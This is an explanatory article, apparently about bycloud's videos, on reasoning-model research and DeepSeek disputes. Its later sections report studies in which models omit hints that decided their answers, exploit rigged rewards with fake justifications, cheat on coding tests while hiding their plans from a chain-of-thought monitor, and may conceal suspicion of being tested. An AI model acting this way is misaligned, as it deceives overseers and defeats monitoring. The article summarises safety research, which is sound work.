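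One objection is that many attempts also allow lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in them, so guessing doesn't explain all the successes. A more serious objection is that the models may have had too little RL. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained one of DeepSeek's small distilled models for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most on tasks where the starting model had been weakest.

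Experiments with artificial problems, where researchers control everything the model has seen, help reconcile these findings. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL made models more capable when earlier training had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. RL on easier problems mostly makes the model more consistent, and RL on much harder ones achieves little.

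The choice of base model has also misled people. Towards AI's *TAI #155* reports that even random rewards substantially raised the maths scores of Qwen 2.5 models. Random rewards carry no information about the right answer, so the training must have brought out something the models could already do. Many follow-up studies of R1 used Qwen models, so their results may not hold for other models.

DeepSeek's best evidence for its view comes from Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, before o1 and so before the web could contain reasoning models' output. After about 10,000 RL updates, it scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The model clearly learned something useful from RL without another reasoning model to imitate. But the web already had many examples of people working through maths problems and correcting themselves,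 so it is still too strong to say that the model's reasoning came "from RL alone".

### 50,000 "illegal" GPUs?

In the description of the allegations video, bycloud is openly sympathetic to DeepSeek, mentions having read its research "for a while", and writes that many of the criticisms "really seem like a big misunderstanding". A viewer's comment quotes a line from the video: "I don't really get the hate that they're getting." The description also links to critics, including a post by the chief executive of Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor.

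The first allegation was that DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips in breach of US export controls. That number came from the head of the data company Scale AI. The channel later passed on rumours in a pinned comment that DeepSeek might have only 2,000 H800s, along with 10,000 older A100s and some H20s, and promised another update. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the View from China* gives a similar estimate of 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s.

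The A100s are the least controversial part. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, which bycloud cites, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought them in 2021, before the controls existed. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the first controls. But the rumoured 2,000 is suspiciously close to the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek reported using to train V3, and a company can own many more chips than it uses in one training run. Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek* still puts the total at around 50,000 Nvidia chips.

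The correction thus replaced one rumour with another, though bycloud did label it as a rumour. DeepSeek's published training runs don't require 50,000 chips, and no public evidence has settled how many it had. Whether it got its chips legally is also unsettled. EM360Tech's *How DeepSeek Raising Global Security Alarms* relays a Reuters report in which a US official said DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

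### "$5mil is bs"

The chapter on cost is the longest, at six minutes. The description links a calculator for training costs, so bycloud probably worked through the calculation, but the title alone doesn't show whether "bs" refers to the figure or to how people interpreted it.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* traces the $5.576 million figure to the technical report on V3, the model underlying R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million hours of H800 time it used by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Those hours amount to about 57 days of training on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and test runs.

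Many people then took it for the price of R1. Princeton CITP's *It Wasn’t Me* links this belief to the panic in which Nvidia's shares fell more than 17 percent in a day. The actual cost of R1's additional training came out only in September 2025, in the Nature supplement:

| Part of the work | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
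| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This led to the opposite mistake. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said DeepSeek had made the model for $300,000, but that figure leaves out the base model. V3 and R1 together come to about $5.9 million, still excluding salaries, failed experiments and the chips. SemiAnalysis was confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs, and Cloud Security Alliance cites SemiAnalysis's estimate of about $1.6 billion for all hardware. Those totals can't be the price of one model either, because the same machines serve many projects. "Bs" was the right verdict on the story that DeepSeek had built a rival to o1 from nothing for $5 million, but it would be an unfair verdict on DeepSeek's own figure.

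### "Stolen data"

In January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of violating OpenAI's terms of service by distilling its models. The chapter's title and bycloud's general remark about misunderstandings are the only evidence of how the video addressed the accusation.

DeepSeek's fullest reply is in the Nature supplement, which describes V3-Base's training data as ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The denial is narrower than the headlines about it, because it concerns the base model's data, particularly in the last part of that training. DeepSeek is much less specific about where the examples for V3's later fine-tuning came from.

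DeepSeek's disclosure of its methods can't settle whether it copied o1, because it doesn't prove where the training data came from. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argued that the disclosure should settle the matter. The experiment with Qwen2-Math does show that a developer could get reasoning from RL without copying a reasoning model, which weakens the claim that DeepSeek must have copied o1.

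In February 2026 OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and disguising its access to them. Anthropic made a similar allegation that month about its Claude models. The bibliography *‘DeepSeek’ directory* summarises Anthropic's count as more than 16 million conversations from over 24,000 fake accounts, for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of those conversations, less than 1 percent, to DeepSeek.

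If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek did use a competitor's model in this way at some point, and "misunderstanding" was too generous to the company. But that isn't evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1 in 2024, and OpenAI has never published the data behind its original accusation.

### "DeepSeek is NOT a side project"

bycloud flatly denies that DeepSeek was the hobby of a hedge fund with spare chips, a story in some coverage that made R1 look even more impressive. This denial is the best supported of the four answers. SemiAnalysis uses nearly the same words, calling DeepSeek "by no means" a side project. High-Flyer, the hedge fund, spun DeepSeek off as a separate company in May 2023 and funded it because outside investors showed little interest.

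*The Madness of High-Flyer*, a Chinese article from that month by 暗涌Waves (2023), reports that the fund was already recruiting for research into artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, well before DeepSeek became famous. It also cites a report that no more than five companies in China, including High-Flyer, had over 10,000 GPUs. In the pinned comment, bycloud names DeepSeek's staff as its main advantage over competitors and repeats SemiAnalysis's report of alleged offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates.

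## Hidden, long and wordless reasoning: the videos of spring 2025

By the spring of 2025 anyone could read R1's chain of thought, and researchers had begun to ask what value it had. bycloud gave the bluntest answer in *Anthropic Just Proved Reasoning AIs Would Silently Cheat*. Three slightly earlier videos covered a Meta model that reasons without words, a "terrifying" finding by Anthropic, and models that "just can't stop yapping".

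### Reasoning without words

The Meta video most likely explains Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. Meta had also worked on predicting "concepts" instead of single words, but bycloud covered that idea in a separate video a few weeks later.

An ordinary language model ends each pass through its layers with a vector, a long list of numbers called the last hidden state. It converts this vector into a token and takes that token as its next input. Coconut, the method introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), removes the conversion. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and $e(x)$ is the vector that represents token $x$, the next input is $e(x_{t+1})$ in a written chain of thought and $h_t$ in Coconut.

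A vector can carry much more information than a word. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the hidden state has 768 numbers, while a token is one choice out of 50,257, or less than 16 bits. On Mia's pencil problem, a model that writes out its steps has to choose a first step. A model that reasons in vectors could in principle put most of the weight on "7 × 12" and some on a mistaken "12 − 15", then choose between them later.

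The model can't learn this from scratch, so Hao and colleagues trained it in stages. It first learned from solutions with every step written out. They then replaced the first written step with two vectors, later the first two steps with four, and so on until no written steps remained. The training scored only the remaining text, so the vectors had to help the model predict that text but didn't have to reproduce the deleted steps.

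The researchers tested the method on GSM8k's grade-school math problems and on ProsQA, a logic test they had created. A ProsQA question gives a set of interlinked statements about invented creatures ("every grimpus is a rorpus") and asks which category one of them belongs to. The model has to find the chain of statements that leads to the answer among several that don't.

| Training | GSM8k accuracy | Tokens | ProsQA accuracy | Tokens |
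|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut's stages, but no vectors | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
| Coconut's vectors, but no stages | 14.4% | 8.2 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

Coconut used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning. It scored nine points lower on maths but almost twenty points higher on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA gain to a kind of parallel search. In one example, the model at first gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a creature called a lempus. One vector later, it gave 0.87 to a descendant of the grimpus, a different creature. A model that writes its steps would normally have committed to the lempus by then.

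The other rows of the table weaken that explanation. On ProsQA, a model that went through the same stages without the vectors scored 95.5 percent, so most of the improvement came from gradually removing the written steps. The vectors helped substantially only on GSM8k, where they raised accuracy from 21.6 to 34.1 percent, but written steps still did better there. Without the stages, Coconut did worse on GSM8k than a model trained to answer immediately. The model in bycloud's title had to learn from written worked solutions before it could reason without words.

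Shibo Hao, the lead author, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that he suspected Coconut would have done better at maths if it had learned to reason in vectors from the start, instead of building on a finished language model. He didn't expect companies to try this any time soon. According to the passage reproduced in the forum thread *Popular science article in Quanta Mag article on "Reasoning in Latent Space"*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already invested heavily in existing designs and would have to re-engineer a lot.

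So far he has been right. Engels, McDougall and colleagues write in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) that most frontier models still reason in natural language, and that whether a wider shift will happen is an open question. Turning every thought into a token wastes a great deal of information, which is an incentive to switch. But models learn to reason in language in their first phase of training, and breaking that habit would probably take a lot more training. Work on fully wordless reasoning is still done at a small scale, where *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses "large-scale" for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

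Among major companies' released models, Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is the closest to Coconut. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over up to 48 rounds, passing both tokens and vectors from one round to the next. Engels and colleagues measured its "opaque serial depth", the longest run of step-by-step computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. If the vectors are unreadable, this run is 28.6 times as long as in the matching ordinary model. However, the researchers could reduce each vector to its eight most probable tokens without lowering benchmark scores. If people can read those tokens, the run is only 1.1 times as long.

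Even so, part of the working can disappear. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following numbers, and then replaced it. Someone who read just the finished text would miss a digit the calculation depended on. Overall, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary model, but Engels and colleagues warn that a differently trained model could be much more opaque.

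### Models that can't stop "yapping"

The video on "yapping" takes up the opposite problem, and its title doesn't identify a paper. The problem comes from how RL rewards answers. Suppose a model solves Mia's problem in 25 tokens in one attempt, and in another uses 300 because it checks the answer four times. Both attempts end in 69 and get a reward of 1, so RL doesn't favor the short one. On hard problems, the extra checking sometimes corrects a wrong answer, which makes long attempts more likely to be rewarded, and the model carries the habit over to easy problems. The flaw that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO lengthens answers further, because it spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token in a long answer is penalized less.

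Researchers call the result overthinking, when a model keeps reasoning although a short, direct answer would have been best. Xingyu Chen and colleagues at Tencent gave an early example in December 2024, when they asked the open model QwQ for the sum of 2 and 3 and it wrote 13 solutions. Nathan Habib, an engineer at Hugging Face, considers overthinking the norm, according to TechRound.

Longer reasoning costs more, and it can also make answers worse. Anthropic researchers posed a riddle in which someone has an apple and an orange, and a friend says there is a 61 percent probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The question is how many fruits the person has, and the answer is two. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got this kind of question wrong more often when they reasoned for longer. Their reasoning began with attempts to use the 61 percent in a calculation,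 turned to the possibility that the answer was simply two, and then returned to the percentage.

This is a limit on the trend in OpenAI's charts, where accuracy rose steadily with test-time compute. Those charts showed results on competition maths, and AIME problems don't include irrelevant percentages to mislead the solver.

The simplest control is a limit on tokens. Google introduced one for Gemini around the time of the video, a "dial" that lets developers decide how much reasoning to pay for. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had described a cruder control, called budget forcing, in *s1*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions, then used a program to control the length of its reasoning. To stop the model, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer with what it has. To keep it going, the program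 replaces that marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model writes it. The model then often rereads its work and sometimes finds a mistake.

Adding "Wait" raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50 to 57 percent. That is an increase from 15 to 17 correct answers out of 30, which is thin evidence for a general method. The gains also levelled off after about six rounds of "Wait", and a model that is kept from finishing can start repeating itself. Budget forcing can also cut a model's reasoning short, a use that is less well known but more relevant to bycloud's question of "how to deal with" long-winded models.

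Cutting a model off in the middle of a calculation is wasteful, though, and it would be better if the model planned for the space it had. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck at Carnegie Mellon trained for this in *L1* (2025). They put a target length in each prompt and changed the reward to

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the model used and the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 0.0003$, a correct answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7 instead of 1. The trained model learned to keep close to the target, and at the same length it was clearly more accurate than a model under budget forcing. Someone still has to choose the target, which brings back the difficulty that Snell and colleagues ran into of telling how hard a question is before answering it.

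Shorter reasoning also leaves less for people to check, so a company that cuts "yapping" to save money may lose some oversight. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of the safety group Apollo Research observes that models' reasoning budgets shrink with every release, although research links more visible reasoning to behaviour that is easier to monitor.

### Did Anthropic prove that models "silently cheat"?

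What overseers would lose depends on how accurately a chain of thought reflects the model's true reasoning. Anthropic wrote in a blog post, quoted by VentureBeat, that there is "no specific reason" why it must reflect that reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, is the study that best fits bycloud's title.

The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one. The hints pointed to wrong answers, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The Decoder gives two examples: one hint said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another told the model that it had unauthorized access to the system, then gave the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether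 the chain of thought mentioned the hint. They also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and R1 39 percent. For the hint about unauthorized access, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because the chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it. Both reasoning models still mentioned hints more often than the ordinary models they were compared with, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, so the training that produced long chains of thought had not made them less honest.

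A separate experiment tested behavior closer to cheating. The researchers built six artificial training environments in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer and RL rewarded the model for choosing it. The model learned to choose the wrong answer in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer with what TechSpot calls "fake justifications".

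"Proved" is fair if the claim is that a chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer. A few clear cases would be enough to show that, and Chen and colleagues found a great many. The experiments give less support to "would silently cheat", which is a broader prediction. Trusting a Stanford professor's answer isn't cheating. The model did exploit a faulty reward in the training environments, but the researchers had designed the reward to be exploited, and exploiting it took no effort.

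That last point matters most for oversight. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as the model's account of itself. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tested this with hints that were harder to use. When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, it nearly always did so in its chain of thought, where a monitor could see it. A model would presumably also need a scratchpad to plan a complicated deception, at least while models can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down.

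Models also write about cheating more openly than bycloud's title suggests. Engels and colleagues cite several studies in which monitors that could read the chain of thought caught far more misbehaviour than monitors that could not, and note that cheating on a task is often visible only in the chain of thought. A monitor that misses most uses of a simple hint can therefore still be well worth having, as long as nobody treats the absence of a warning as proof of good behaviour.

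The four titles show only a little of what bycloud thinks about AI risk. bycloud considered Anthropic's safety findings worth two videos within a couple of months and pitched both at a general audience. One title puts "terrifying" in quotation marks, perhaps because it is someone else's word or because bycloud doubts it. That title also fits more than one Anthropic study, so its claim can't be tested. The other title uses "Just Proved" without quotation marks, but neither shows whether bycloud expects AI to be dangerous.

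### Training against the text

Chen and colleagues studied models that nobody had deliberately trained to hide anything. A developer can train a model to hide things by accident if the reward depends on what the chain of thought contains. For example, if every chain that mentions taking a shortcut is penalized, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and the second is often easier.

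Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read the chain of thought, and the researchers penalized any plan to cheat that it found. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote down its plans to, so anyone relying on the text would have thought the problem was going away. This is stronger evidence for "silently cheat" than the hint tests, because the model was avoiding real work and had been trained with a penalty for revealing its plans.

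Companies can also make the text part of the reward by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for several such errors, one of which affected about 8 percent of the training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood adds that Anthropic's case for the model's safety didn't rely much on chains of thought. It credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding the problem, and says that OpenAI's models seem to write down intentions to misbehave quite readily. How much a chain of thought reveals therefore depends partly on how carefully a company trained the model, which outsiders usually can't check.

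Engels and colleagues also list a model's suspicion that it is being tested among the things a monitor can detect in the text. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it acts when it believes nobody is checking. If training had taught the model to leave its suspicions out of the text, researchers could easily mistake its behaviour in the test for how it normally acts.
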